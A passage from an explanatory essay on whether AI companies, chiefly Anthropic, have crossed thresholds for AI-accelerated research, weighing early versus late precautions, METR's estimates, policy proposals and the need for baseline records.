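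METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, and its interval extends well to either side. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, depending on whether they need only a plausible case or want the whole interval to lie above 2. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

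### When to act

The dispute over thresholds is about whether it is worse to take precautions too early, based on component tests, or too late, after waiting for end-to-end proof.

The case for acting early is that evidence arrives late. METR's estimate describes a year that has already passed, and producing it took eleven weeks, which partly overlapped with that year. If progress has doubled in speed, as much will change during a six-month wait for better evidence as used to change in a year. Statistical caution adds to the delay. If the interval stays as wide relative to the estimate as it is now, its lower end will not reach 2 until the estimate reaches about 2.5, so a company that waits for that degree of certainty will pass its own threshold long before it can say so.

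Waiting may not bring clearer evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Expert forecasts are not a reliable substitute for measurement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's assessment, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

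In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic's risk report for concentrating on whether a model could fully automate research, and so missing the possibility that progress might speed up substantially before full automation. METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators.

People who prefer to wait can point out that component evidence has often been misleading. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A rule to slow down once AI wrote most of a company's code would have applied to Google DeepMind, which measured no acceleration. False alarms can also do harm. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets less cautious developers catch up, and that one company pausing alone would achieve much less than a pause that others join and can verify.

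Political positions do not follow this division neatly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could manage the slowdown themselves. Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators, and President Trump rejected any new rules. They mostly disagree about who should decide, and better measurements would not resolve that.

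One way to reduce the conflict is to decide how to respond before the evidence arrives. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes identifying the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to shift computing power and staff toward spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. This plan avoids slowing anything based on a forecast alone. But it will work only if the people who set the thresholds also say what counts as crossing them, including what margin of error they will accept and who can see the data.

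More burdensome precautions should also require stronger evidence. Letting outside evaluators in, saving old models and recording how long work takes all involve little effort, and the component evidence already justifies them. Halting a company's largest training run is expensive, so that decision should rest on a measured acceleration with a credible account of its cause. METR has produced roughly that for Anthropic, although readers can't see some of the evidence.

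Companies need to make some of the easier measurements soon, because it is getting harder to compare current work with work done without AI or with earlier models. METR already struggles to find developers who will work without AI, and each new generation of staff will have less experience of doing so. A company that wants to know in 2028 how much AI has sped up its research will need records of how long the same work took with earlier models, which it can collect only while people still use those models.
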